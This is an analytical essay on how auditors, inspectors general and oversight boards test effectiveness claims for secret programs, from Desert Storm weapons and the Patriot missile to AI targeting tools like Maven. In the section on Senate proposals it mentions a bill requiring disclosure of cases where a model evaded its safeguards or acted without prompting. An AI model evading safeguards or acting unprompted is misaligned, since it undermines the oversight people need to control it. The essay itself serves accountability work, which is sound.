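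| A radar jammer proved itself against enemy radars (Northrop) | Deleted from the public version |

The bomb counts show that the company could not support its slogan with those strikes. They don't prove that the first bomb usually missed, because commanders may have ordered several to be safe.

GAO also compared types of aircraft. It counted a target as fully successful if, according to the last damage report, the attack had met its objective and no further strike was necessary. Of the 209 assessed targets that F-117s helped attack, 122 were fully successful, or 58 percent. The figure was 60 percent for the cheaper F-16 and 76 percent for the F-111F, an older bomber that also used laser-guided bombs. GAO concluded that the more expensive aircraft were not generally more capable.

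The Pentagon objected strongly. The Spokesman-Review reported that Frederick Frostic, a deputy assistant secretary of defense, called the analysis simplistic. He argued that GAO could not compare the more complex weapons with older ones because the complex weapons had faced the toughest defenses. The editorial *GAO Launches a Dud* in Air & Space Forces Magazine said it was "difficult to imagine worse military advice."

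Frostic had a good point about the comparison, since an aircraft sent against harder targets may do worse than a less capable one. GAO could partly answer him because conventional aircraft also attacked nearly 51 percent of the F-117's strategic targets. On targets that the F-117 and the F-111F shared, the F-111F reported a higher rate of hits. But the aircraft might have struck those targets on different nights, after the defenses had weakened. Several types of aircraft had also often bombed a target before anyone assessed the damage, so GAO could not tell which had destroyed it. Frostic's objection applies much less to the hit-rate finding, because strong defenses do not explain why records of a claimed hit contradict each other.

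The damage reports were imperfect ground truth. They covered only 357 of the 862 strategic targets, chosen because commanders wanted to know about them, and inspectors had seldom checked the damage on the ground. They also left out targets that planners had missed. Analysts judged that the bombing had destroyed 16 of 21 known nuclear, biological and chemical sites, or 76 percent. But American intelligence had identified fewer than 15 percent of Iraq's nuclear-related facilities before the air campaign ended, so the search for these sites had very low recall.

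### How the Desert Storm report became public

GAO finished a classified report in July 1996 and published a short summary, *Operation Desert Storm Air War*, the same month. At Dingell's request, the Pentagon then reviewed the classification of the full report and cleared about 85 percent of the classified material for release. GAO published the new version in June 1997, marking where it had deleted the material that was still classified.

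The review shows that an agency can release a good deal of evidence about secret weapons while protecting some details. Some of the 85 percent had probably become less sensitive since the war, and some may never have needed protection. Readers could now check much of GAO's reasoning about the F-117, but they had to trust GAO that the Tomahawk's real hit rate was lower than the Pentagon's figure had implied, and they did not learn how much lower.

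A similar audit of Maven would need complete logs and evidence of what each target turned out to be. The damage reports were valuable because they came from outside the units that had dropped the bombs. If the only later evidence about a Maven target came from the team that struck it, GAO would have little to check the logs against.

Slow audits would also be a problem. More than five years passed between the war and the first report, and an AI vendor would have replaced its models many times in that period. An old score would still show whether officials had described their evidence honestly, which matters when they make their next claim. Auditors also depend on other people's measurements, so the cuts at the operational test office that GAO reviewed in June 2026 may leave them with less to check.

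### The independence of inspectors general

An inspector general who fears dismissal may choose safer subjects or soften a finding, and outsiders would have trouble noticing either. On January 24, 2025, President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including Storch, who had moved from the NSA to the Pentagon. The White House cited changing priorities but did not give Congress the 30 days' notice or the detailed reason for each dismissal that the law required.

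Storch and seven others sued. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes ruled that the dismissals had broken the law, but she declined to reinstate the eight because the president could give the notice and dismiss them again. The notice rule therefore delays a dismissal and makes the president explain it, but does not prevent it. The administration argued that the president has constitutional authority to remove such officials. Supporters of that view point out that an unelected executive official whom the president cannot remove is accountable to hardly anyone.

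That same month Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered changes to how the Pentagon's inspectors general handle complaints. He said people had "weaponized" the process, and that slow investigations of weak or repeated complaints made commanders afraid to take risks. His order called for staff to judge a complaint's credibility within about a week and to track people who complain repeatedly. He also said there would be no more anonymous complaints. Long investigations can ruin the career of an officer who did nothing wrong, and a deadline might help. But a week is very little time to judge a technical allegation about a classified system, and an engineer named on the complaint could lose their clearance and career.

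The changes mainly concern complaints of misconduct and do not directly restrict audits, but they could reduce the number of audits that begin with a tip. The Pentagon inspector general's audit of Trailblazer, a failed NSA program, began that way. Tips matter more for secret programs because journalists and customers cannot easily spot the failures.

In December 2025, after Storch's dismissal and under an acting head, the Pentagon inspector general's office reported that Secretary Hegseth had broken department policy by sending details of a planned attack in Yemen over the messaging app Signal from a personal phone. This is good evidence that the office could still criticize the secretary when the events were already public and Congress had asked for an investigation. An audit of an obscure classified AI tool would not have that publicity or a request from Congress behind it.

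GAO is better protected from the executive branch because it belongs to Congress. Its head, the comptroller general, serves a single 15-year term, and only Congress can remove them. Congress also controls GAO's budget, which House appropriators proposed cutting roughly in half in 2025, though the final law kept it about level.

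## Legislative inquiries and oversight boards that read secret case files

An agency that won't publish test scores may cite successes instead, such as a terrorist plot that it says a secret program helped to stop. Investigators with clearances can check such a claim by reading the case file. Two American inquiries did this at length, one into the NSA's collection of telephone records and the other into the CIA's interrogation of prisoners. Officials had defended both programs with success stories, as they now defend AI tools, though neither inquiry concerned AI.

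### How to check a success story

Investigators start with the agency's list of successes. For each one, they gather the records of everyone who worked on the case, including people at other agencies, and arrange them by date. They note what the program supplied and what those working on the case already knew by then. Then they ask whether the same result would have come at about the same time without the program.

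No case file can fully show what would have happened without the program, but the dates in it often provide most of the answer. If the FBI already had a suspect's telephone number on Monday, a program that supplied the same number on Wednesday did not identify the suspect.

The agency chooses which successes to list, presumably its best ones. If the case files don't support them, the rest of the program's work is unlikely to look better. If the files do, the investigator has learned that the program can succeed but not how often it does. Measuring that would require a random sample of everything the program produced, including the leads that wasted people's time.

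### The telephone records program

Under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, the NSA collected records of a large share of Americans' telephone calls every day and kept them for five years. The records showed which numbers had called each other, when and for how long, but not what anyone said. When analysts had reason to suspect that a number was connected to terrorism, they could look up its contacts, the contacts of those contacts, and the contacts of that third group.

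After the contractor Edward Snowden exposed the telephone records program in June 2013, intelligence officials compiled a list of 54 counterterrorism cases in which either that program or a separate one for collecting foreigners' communications had "contributed to a success story." Supporters often wrongly described these as 54 foiled plots. Telephone records had played a part in only 12 of the cases.

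The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board examined all 12. At the time it had five members, four of them part-time, and two permanent staff. The digital rights group EFF (2014) filed the board's report as evidence in a lawsuit over the program. According to the report, the board read classified files, asked the agencies follow-up questions and received secret briefings. It considered what the records had accomplished in each case and whether narrower requests could have done the same. It then sorted the results into seven kinds of success.

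| Kind of success | Cases, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Showing that a known foreign suspect or plot had no American contacts | 5 |
| Adding or confirming details about known suspects or plots | 7 |
| Helping investigators rank urgent leads | 4 |
| Identifying an unknown suspect | 1 (arguably) |
| Discovering that a known suspect had entered the United States | 0 |
| Discovering a plot | 0 |
| Disrupting a plot | 0 |

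The numbers add up to 17 because some cases fell under more than one heading.

The best-known case was Najibullah Zazi's plan to bomb the New York subway in 2009. The NSA came across Zazi by intercepting emails to an al-Qaeda courier in Pakistan. FBI agents followed him to New York, and he gave up the plan when he learned they were watching him. The telephone records later supplied a previously unknown number for one of his accomplices. But the FBI already knew about the accomplice and didn't arrest him until January 2010, so getting the number quickly made no visible difference.

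The program's strongest case was Basaaly Moalin's. In 2007 the NSA noticed an indirect link between a San Diego number and a Somali one that it associated with the militant group al-Shabaab. The FBI traced the San Diego number to Moalin, whom it had investigated before, and reopened his case. In 2013 a jury convicted him and three others of sending money to al-Shabaab. The board accepted that the NSA's tip had prompted the investigation. However, the number had already come up in other FBI investigations, so agents might have noticed it anyway. The NSA also may not have needed the whole country's records to find a link to one Somali number.

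A federal appeals court reviewed the classified record of Moalin's case in 2020 and ruled that the telephone records had not tainted the evidence at his trial. The court added that if officials' public statements had given a different impression, that impression did not match the classified record.

In the remaining cases, the records either repeated what the FBI had learned elsewhere or showed that a foreign plot had no American connection. The board concluded that the program had not made a "concrete difference" to the outcome of any investigation of a threat to the United States. It also checked the program's three claimed advantages separately and found no concrete result that had depended on the faster searches, the five years of history or the wider reach.

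If the 12 cases had been a random sample, finding no decisive one among them would still leave room for a fair number elsewhere. The 95 percent upper limit on the share of decisive cases would be:

1 − 0.05^(1/12) ≈ 22%

But the agencies had picked these cases as successes, so the true share was probably much lower.

Congressional hearings had already weakened the claim about 54 plots. In October 2013 Senator Patrick Leahy, who had read the classified list, got the NSA's director to agree that the 54 cases were not all plots. A hearing can be a good test of an effectiveness claim when the questioner has seen the files.

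### The argument that a program is like insurance

Three board members recommended ending the program, while Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook dissented. Brand argued that a preventive program can be worth having before it has stopped anything, because the records would be ready when investigators faced another large plot. Some officials had compared the program to a burglar alarm or fire insurance.

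The arithmetic partly supports Brand. Suppose that a program would stop one attack every 10 years on average. The chance that it would stop none in seven years, about as long as the program had run under court orders, is:

e^(−7/10) ≈ 50%

Seven years without a decisive case is therefore weak evidence that the program could not prevent a rare disaster, but much stronger evidence that it was not regularly preventing attacks.

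An agency could make the insurance argument for almost any program that hasn't worked yet, so the argument needs its own evidence. Reviewers can get some by checking how the program did, or would have done, in past emergencies. The majority pointed out that the telephone records had given no warning of the subway plot or of the attempts to bomb an airliner on Christmas Day 2009 and Times Square in 2010.

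Brand thought the program's records could have been instrumental in preventing the September 11 attacks. Before the attacks, one of the hijackers had called an al-Qaeda safe house in Yemen from San Diego, and the NSA had listened without knowing where he was. The majority replied that the NSA knew the safe house's number and could have asked telephone companies for calls to that number alone. The CIA also knew that the man had an American visa but hadn't told the FBI. The majority had the stronger argument, because the program's defenders needed to show that bulk collection would have worked where a narrower request would not.

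Cook objected that the majority cared too much about whether the program had stopped a specific attack. Cook argued that a tool also has value if it helps investigators rank leads, confirm other intelligence or rule out an American connection. But Cook agreed that the government had not shown that the program, as designed, justified its potential risks to privacy. Cook also urged the agencies to develop measures of how well their programs work. Neither dissent named a decisive case that the majority had missed.

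Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015 and created a narrower program, which the board also reviewed, in which telephone companies kept the records. Setzer (2020), in *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Releases Report*, writes that 15 intelligence reports cited the records between 2015 and 2019, and that only two gave the FBI information it didn't already have. The FBI vetted one person because of the first of those two and took no further action. The program produced one significant investigation in those years.

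### The Senate study of CIA interrogation

After September 11, the CIA held suspected terrorists at secret sites and subjected some of them to waterboarding and other harsh methods, which it called "enhanced interrogation techniques." The Senate Intelligence Committee studied the whole program, including its brutality. Part of the study examined whether the methods had produced the intelligence that the CIA credited to them.

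The CIA had told the White House, the Justice Department and Congress that the best measure of effectiveness was examples of plots thwarted and terrorists captured. Reuters' *U.S. Senate report on CIA practices* reproduces the committee's finding on this claim. The committee's staff traced the source of the intelligence in 20 of the examples the CIA had cited most often and most prominently.

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Committee Study of the Central Intelligence Agency's Detention and Interrogation Program* (2014) concluded that none of the 20 claimed successes held up. The Christian Science Monitor's *The CIA misled the White House and Congress* reports that in some cases, the staff found no relationship between the success and anything detainees had said during or after the harsh treatment. In the others, either the government already had the information from another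 source or the detainee had given it before the CIA used the techniques.

Much of this depended on dates. The CIA credited its interrogation of a prisoner, Abu Zubaydah, with the capture of Jose Padilla, an American accused of planning to set off a radioactive bomb. But Abu Zubaydah had described Padilla to FBI agents in April 2002, and the FBI arrested Padilla in May. The CIA didn't begin waterboarding Abu Zubaydah until August. The committee's Republicans replied that interrogators had already deprived him of sleep in April, a method the CIA later included among its techniques. So even with exact dates, people can disagree about what a program achieved if nobody has defined when it began.

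KEYT, a California television station, reports that the committee spent more than five years and $40 million analyzing about 6.3 million pages. The full study runs to 6,700 pages and remains classified, while the public summary has 525. Most of the evidence came from the CIA's own internal documents, according to PBS's *The CIA Torture Report*. This made the findings harder to dismiss as the work of hostile witnesses. But the staff used records of earlier interviews and did not interview the CIA officers involved, some of whom faced a criminal investigation for part of that time.

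The CIA admitted mistakes but maintained that the program had been effective. Its best argument was that an agency may hold information for years without seeing that it matters. The CIA said that it had early reports about the courier who eventually led it to Osama bin Laden, but that detainees' statements had helped the courier stand out from many other associates. The agency's director, John Brennan, said that detainees had given useful information, but conceded that whether the harsh methods had caused them to do so was "unknowable."

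Republicans on the committee did not take part in the study, and six of the seven signed a dissent saying they had no doubt that the program had saved lives. According to MPR News' *Report says CIA misled Senate, White House on interrogation program* (2014), they wrote that Brennan had privately called the study a "prosecutor's brief" before he became director. But Chambliss, Burr and colleagues describe their own document, *Minority Views*, as a critique of the study rather than the product of a separate investigation. The public therefore got one large inquiry by one party's staff and a rebuttal by the other. Two teams working separately from the same files would have provided better evidence.

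The two sides also fought over access. The CIA made the committee's staff work in a building it had leased in Virginia, on a computer network it had set up. In 2014 the agency searched the staff's side of the network because it suspected they had obtained an internal CIA review without permission. The CIA's inspector general found that five employees had improperly accessed the committee's files, though a board appointed by the agency later cleared them. The White House withheld about 9,400 documents, which could have helped either side. A reviewer who reads files on the agency's computers may also reveal to the agency which cases look weak.

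### Case files for an AI tool

Intelligence officials already tell success stories about AI. Fortune (2024) reports that a Silicon Valley firm used AI to analyze unclassified data on Chinese fentanyl trafficking, and that the results "far exceeded human-only analysis." The firm found twice as many companies and 400 percent more people involved in illegal or suspicious trade.

A reviewer would first check how many of the additional people the software named were traffickers. Suppose human analysts had named 100 people, of whom 80 were traffickers, and the software had named 500, of whom 150 were. The software would have named 400 percent more people but only 88 percent more traffickers. The reviewer would also check whether the analysts had the same data and as much time. The reviewer would then follow a random sample of the names to see whether investigators opened a case on each person and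 whether customs officers or the police already knew about them.

Inquiries and oversight boards need records that agencies have to start keeping before a review begins. The most basic is the detailed log that a buyer also needs, with a list of the documents behind each answer. Without it, a reviewer can't tell whether the tool found a link or an analyst found it and then asked the tool to write it up.

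The agency should also save each draft so that reviewers can see what people changed. Heavy editing may mean the tool did poorly, but a lack of edits doesn't mean the answer was right. Defense One describes research from the Wharton business school in which people using language models spent less and less time checking the answers, and relied even on answers they knew were wrong. A log showing that an analyst approved a report is therefore poor evidence that the analyst checked it. A record of whether the analyst opened the underlying documents, and for how long, would be better evidence.

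Timing matters because many claims for AI are about speed. Suppose a tool flags a suspicious ship at 9:00, an analyst reads the alert at 11:00, and a colleague without the tool finds the same ship at 11:30. The tool gave the team a lead of half an hour rather than two and a half hours, because the analyst didn't read the alert until 11:00.

What analysts would have known without the tool is the hardest thing to reconstruct later, as the argument about the courier showed. An agency could ask analysts to write down their own judgment before they see the tool's answer, at least in a random share of cases. This would take some time, but it would produce a dated record that didn't depend on memory.

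Reviewers of AI can also give the original documents to analysts who have never seen the case and don't have the tool. If seven out of 10 reach the same conclusion in the same time, the tool probably made little difference. The analysts must not know how the case ended, which rules out famous cases. The Senate staff had no equivalent test, because nobody could repeat an interrogation without the harsh methods.

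At least two people should grade each file separately, and the agency should report how often they agree. High agreement can mislead when nearly every case gets the same grade. Two graders who each pick 90 percent of cases at random and call them useful will agree 82 percent of the time. The grades should also include harm. The oversight board's seven headings all described kinds of success, which suited a list of successes but would leave nowhere to record that an AI tool sent people after the wrong ship.

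### The false report about a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report warned that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts of a nuclear weapons program, according to CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026).

*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) summarizes the rest of CNN's account. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot reportedly combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military. Aircraft had taken off and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials looked at the underlying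 intelligence and called off the operation.

CNN relied on four people familiar with the episode, and neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific responded to its questions. One of the four called the report "entirely false," but CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying. The account is specific and plausible, and would be fairly easy to check against the chatbot's logs, the drafts and the times people read them.

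The file might also show that AI was less to blame than the story suggests. If the manifest was ambiguous or an intercept was misleading, an analyst working without AI might have made the same mistake. The second use of AI seems more clearly harmful, because the familiar format apparently made a chatbot's guess look like a conventional intelligence report. An officer who knew the claim came from a chatbot might have asked for the evidence before the aircraft took off.

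One failure is no better a measure of the tool's usual accuracy than one success would be. The same command may have written thousands of sound reports with the chatbot's help, or it may have circulated other false ones that nobody caught. CNN found that the military has no single standard for verifying AI-generated information, so even the Pentagon may not know how accurate the tool usually is.

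### What Congress asks for now

Within days of the story, three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, according to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026). They asked for inspectors general to have unrestricted access to investigate the ship incident and a strike in Minab, Iran. Officials had not said whether a person verified the target in Minab, according to Air Force Times. The senators also wanted the inspectors general to look for other serious failures of AI-assisted targeting that the public hadn't heard about, and to disclose more of what they find.

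The request for undisclosed failures is the most useful part of the letter for judging effectiveness, because it could produce a more complete count of failures. The inspectors general would still need to compare that count with how many times the tools were used. News reports up to early December 2026 mention no inquiry opened in response, though an inspector general could have started one without announcing it.

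The Department of War Office of Inspector General had already begun some work on AI before the letter. Its *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026), a notice dated June 29, announced a new evaluation to several offices, including the NGA. Judging by the title, the inspector general will check whether officials carried out earlier recommendations, which could easily be done without reading any case files.

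Congress learns about secret AI mostly through briefings, hearings and reports required by law. In a briefing, the agency normally picks the examples, so members hear a list like the 54 cases but don't see the files behind it. Required reports are more systematic, but agencies tend to include only what the law requires. The defense authorization act for 2025 requires yearly reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Members can learn from these which weapons are in use, but not how often they hit the right target. The 2026 act requires the Pentagon to set up a team to develop a common way of assessing AI models, which might eventually give the committees scores they can compare.

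A newer proposal would make companies report to the Pentagon. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a bill by Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand that would cover companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more. These companies would have to disclose who can access a model's weights and past cases in which a model evaded its safeguards or acted without prompting. They would have 72 hours to report a national security incident, such as the theft of weights, and seven days to report a material vulnerability or worrying behavior by the model. They would also have to certify every 90 days that their information was still accurate.

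The bill is mainly about security, and Vincent mentions no requirement to report accuracy. A company could comply fully even if its model misread one manifest in 10. The Pentagon would still receive dated records of some failures, and auditors might later be able to use those records.

The Pentagon has also started to use AI to draft some of its reports to Congress. This may help officials meet deadlines they often miss, and a careful official can correct a draft. But a committee that receives a well-written report on an AI tool's performance has the same problem as the officers who read about the Chinese ship. Its staff would need to ask for the logs and a sample of the case files, and check the report's claims against them.

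## What outsiders can measure from public evidence

People without a security clearance can often find out what a weapon hit, even though they cannot read an agency's logs or case files. Television crews film attacks, companies sell satellite images of the ruins, and relatives name the dead. This evidence is mostly useful for checking claims about operations, such as the claim that AI reduces civilian harm.

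| Public evidence | What outsiders can learn from it | Claims it can help to check |
|---|---|---|
| Video | When and where a weapon exploded, and sometimes that it missed | Operations |
| Satellite images | What stood at a site, when it changed and what the attack destroyed | Operations, and whether a target's label was correct |
| Wreckage and craters | The type of weapon and the extent of the damage | Operations |
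| Casualty records | A minimum number of civilian deaths, by place and date | Operations |
| Released files | What officials knew and decided, and occasionally test scores | Potentially all four kinds |

Outsiders can't determine a model's accuracy from a wrong label, because they rarely know whether a model produced it. Without access to files, they have almost no way to check claims about a tool's speed or a team's decisions.

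Released files can also show how carefully an agency counts. The New York Times obtained more than 1,000 Pentagon assessments of reported civilian harm and sent reporters to some of the sites. It found that officials had dismissed many allegations with little evaluation and left hundreds of deaths uncounted. The Pentagon's count for the air campaign against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria was then 1,417 civilian deaths. In *U.S.-led Coalition in Iraq & Syria*, the monitoring group Airwars estimates 8,264 to 13,360, about six to nine times as many. Airwars works mainly from local reports, so it can miss deaths where nobody is reporting and can blame the wrong air force.

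### The Patriot's shrinking success rate

In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired modified Scud missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia, and the US Army tried to shoot them down with Patriot missiles built by Raytheon. During the war, President Bush told workers at a Raytheon plant that Patriots had intercepted 41 of 42 Scuds. An Army general later told Congress that "intercepted" meant only that a Patriot and a Scud had crossed paths in the sky.

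| Date | Who | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| February 1991 | President Bush | 41 of 42 Scuds "intercepted" (98%) |
| Later in 1991 | Army | About 80% success in Saudi Arabia and 50% in Israel |
| February 1992 | Patriot project manager | 70% success overall |
| April 1992 | Army | About 70% in Saudi Arabia and 40% in Israel |
| September 1992 | GAO | Strong evidence of a kill in about 9% of engagements |

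Nine officials from the Patriot program office and related organizations produced the Army's assessment. They drew on reports from military personnel. The intelligence officials who had collected many of the reports called them unverified and contradictory. The team also counted a Scud's breakup or its warhead's failure to explode as evidence of a hit, but some Scuds that no Patriot had engaged also broke up or failed to explode. If 30 percent of Scuds were duds anyway, about 12 of 40 engaged Scuds would be duds even if every Patriot missed.

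In April 1992 GAO told Congress that the two main documents behind the project manager's 70 percent figure did not support it. The same day, Hildreth (1992), a specialist at the Congressional Research Service, questioned whether the Army's data were consistent and complete, and said classification was one reason accurate information was hard to get.

GAO then examined the engagements in which the Army was most confident of success. In September GAO reported strong evidence, such as a disabled Scud with Patriot fragments embedded in it, for about 9 percent of engagements, or roughly four out of 46. Another 16 percent had weaker support, such as radar data showing that the Patriot had come close.

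The 9 percent is the share of Patriot engagements with good evidence of success, though it is sometimes quoted as the system's success rate. Nobody could tell what had happened in most of the other engagements, because the Army had not collected the necessary data.

### What the news videos could settle

Theodore Postol, a physicist and professor of security policy at MIT, tried to use television footage to measure how often Patriot missiles missed Scuds. GAO's *Postol's Video Analysis* (1992) reports that he reviewed more than 140 tapes and found 31 attempts to intercept a Scud. He classed 24 as clear misses. In the other seven, the fireball from the Patriot's warhead covered the Scud. He judged two of these, and possibly a third, to be hits because the light from the Scud changed as it came out of the fireball. He saw no sign that a Patriot had destroyed a Scud's warhead, even in the hits.

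Robert Stein of Raytheon published a rebuttal, and the Army's White Sands Missile Range made its own analysis of the footage. GAO also interviewed experts from universities, industry and the Army, who raised several objections:

- News cameras recorded 30 frames a second, while the Army's test cameras recorded 120 to 250. The two missiles could move up to 70 meters relative to each other between one video field and the next (a field is half a frame).
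- One camera cannot measure how far apart two objects are along its line of sight.
- Postol thought the fireballs looked more than 100 meters wide, while a daytime test photograph showed a burst of about 10 meters.
- The networks had pooled their tapes and may have spliced them, so a clip could combine parts of different engagements.

The camera-speed objection matters most for near misses. Postol's estimated miss distances ranged from less than 50 meters to more than 1,800. An error of 70 meters could make a hit look like a miss of 50 meters, but not one of 1,800. The fireball objection may be weaker than it looks, because a bright flash can overexpose a camera's image at night. Postol based his distance scale on a much smaller ball of hot gas, 5 to 8 meters in radius, which is close to the size in the Army's photograph.

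Footage from a single camera is also better for detecting misses than hits. Two missiles that overlap on screen may be far apart in depth. But if they are clearly separated on screen at the moment of the explosion, they were at least that far apart in the sky, provided the analyst has the scale and timing right.

The selection of tapes is a harder problem, because the Army fired about 158 Patriots, often two or more at one Scud, and the 31 attempts on tape were not a random sample. But chance alone would hardly explain the result. If pairs of Patriots stopped 70 percent of Scuds and the shots were independent, each Patriot would hit about 45 percent of the time, or about 14 times in 31 attempts. Even if all seven obscured cases were hits, the probability of seeing so few would be below 1 percent. To defend a rate that high, the Army had to show that the tapes were seriously unrepresentative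 or that Postol had misread them.

GAO concluded that nobody could rely on the tapes to determine how many Scuds the Patriots had hit or missed. It reviewed the arguments and interviewed experts but did not do its own technical review of the videos. Pentagon officials and Postol both generally agreed with its findings. They could both agree because GAO had been asked whether the tapes could conclusively prove that Patriots hit no Scuds at all, and evidence too weak to prove that can still make a claimed success rate of 70 or 98 percent very doubtful.

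At the end of the 1990s, a panel of physicists convened by the American Physical Society reviewed the debate and found that the tapes contradicted the Army's scores. It also found that critics had not overturned the main conclusions that Postol and his colleague George Lewis had drawn from the tapes. The review strengthened the case that the Patriot had done badly, but the panel could not determine a reliable success rate because the Army had never recorded the necessary data.

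Postol also argued that the Patriots had not reduced damage in the parts of Israel they were sent to protect. The damage record is weaker evidence than the tapes because, with only a few dozen Scuds, the totals depended heavily on whether one landed on an apartment block or in a field.

Outsiders could see the war's worst Patriot failure, but no video of it could have revealed the cause or the warning that preceded it. On February 25, 1991, a Scud killed 28 American soldiers at a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traced the failure to a software fault that made the system's tracking less accurate the longer it ran. After more than 100 hours running continuously, its timing was off by about a third of a second, in which a Scud travels more than half a kilometer, so the radar was looking in the wrong part of the sky. Israeli data had alerted Army officials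 to the loss of accuracy two weeks before the attack.

### Civilian deaths in Somalia before and after Maven

In November 2026 Airwars and The Intercept published *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), which tries to find Maven's effect on civilians in public records. *Maven's dawn* notes that the number of AI-aided strikes in Iraq and Syria remains classified, so its comparison uses Somalia, where the US was fighting the militant group al-Shabaab. According to Katrina Manson's reporting, the military introduced Maven in Somalia in December 2017, the same month as in Iraq and Syria.

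Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the figures for the two years on either side of that date, and readers can use them to calculate deaths per strike.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with civilians reported killed or injured | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

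Minimum civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The extra strikes therefore account for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher toll per strike accounts for about 19.

The change in the share of harmful strikes could be due to chance. About 9 of the 64 earlier strikes (one in seven) were harmful, compared with about 31 of the 153 later ones (just over one in five). That is a rise of 6 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from a fall of about 4 points to a rise of about 17.

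The counts also depend on which reports Airwars includes. The two minimums add up to 104 deaths in four years, but an archived Airwars page, *US Forces in Somalia*, gives a range of 91 to 167 for the whole campaign. That range includes only incidents that the US had confirmed or that at least two credible sources had reported. The new study probably includes weaker reports or later revisions. The same page shows that the US had admitted five deaths.

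### Other explanations for the rise

The strongest rival explanation is a change in the rules for strikes. The Intercept (2020) reported that in March 2017 President Trump designated parts of Somalia as "areas of active hostilities," which removed a requirement for near certainty that a strike would not injure or kill noncombatants. Looser rules would likely produce both more strikes and more harm per strike, with or without AI.

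The new rules took effect about nine months before Maven arrived, so the "before" period mixes strikes under the old and new rules. A better comparison would split the data into three periods: before March 2017, from March to December 2017, and after Maven's arrival. If harm rose in the second period and then stayed level, the rules would be the more likely cause. The nine months may contain too few strikes for a clear answer, but Airwars has the dates and could publish figures for each period.

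Shabibi also names other changes, including that lower-ranking commanders could approve strikes and that the military used private contractors more. Heavier fighting could have mattered too, because strikes supporting ground troops often leave less time to check for civilians.

The number of strikes is a rival explanation, but it may also be partly an effect of Maven, which was meant to find more targets and speed up attacks. If Maven caused some of the additional strikes, comparing deaths per strike misses the civilian deaths those strikes added to the total.

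Better reporting could account for the higher share of harmful strikes. If Airwars had picked up half of the harmful strikes in the first period and 72 percent in the second, the recorded share would have risen from 14 to 20 percent without any change in the true share. The 50 and 72 percent rates are invented. Better reporting could also have lowered the recorded share, if journalists had started to record more strikes that harmed nobody.

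Outsiders also don't know how many of the 153 strikes used Maven. Suppose Maven doubled the share of harmful strikes from 14 to 28 percent, but commanders used it in only one strike in five. The overall share would rise to about 17 percent. In a sample this small, nobody could distinguish that increase from chance, and a large benefit would be just as hard to detect.

Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, The Intercept's version of the study, says there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The Somali data are consistent with that, but they don't show that Maven increased harm, although a reader could easily infer this from the headline. They also don't rule out that Maven prevented some of the harm the new rules would otherwise have caused. Shabibi concedes much of this, writing that drawing significant conclusions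 about AI's role is "nigh impossible" while the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it.

Officials and vendors who claim that AI protects civilians should supply the evidence. A Palantir spokesperson said Maven's "superior technology" is critical to protecting civilians in war, but Bot Mutiny quotes no data from the company and reports no response from the Pentagon.

### The Minab school

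On February 28, 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. A United Nations fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, according to *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026). The local prosecutor put the toll at 156. Shalev reports that the weapon was a Tomahawk, which only the United States fired in that war. In May, the head of US Central Command, which ran the campaign, conceded that the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile.

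According to Anzalone (2026) in *UN Report*, the mission found that the school building itself was the target and rejected the idea that a missile aimed at a neighboring military site had gone astray. It also found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. Reasonable grounds are a lower standard than proof in a criminal trial, and the finding leaves open whether the planners knew that the building was a school. The mission wrote to Washington three times and got no answer.

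Strong public evidence shows that the building was a school. *El mortal ataque a una escuela en Irán*, a news article reposted by an Argentine defense faculty, cites satellite images that Amnesty International used to date changes at the site to between 2013 and 2016. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* describes images showing new walls and a separate entrance. Reuters found that the school also had its own website. Anyone who checked could have learned that the building's military label was out of date.

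Most of what is known about why the military didn't act on this comes from anonymous officials. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), in *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭*, relays American reports that an intelligence analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system with no link to the main military intelligence database. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, also reports the missed note and the unconnected systems. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), citing three CNN sources, adds that the military ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence.

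Accounts of the role of AI differ more. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Semafor's sources blamed people working from old information. Both could be right, because software may recommend a school as a target if its database lists the school as a military building, and an officer who trusts the same database may approve it.

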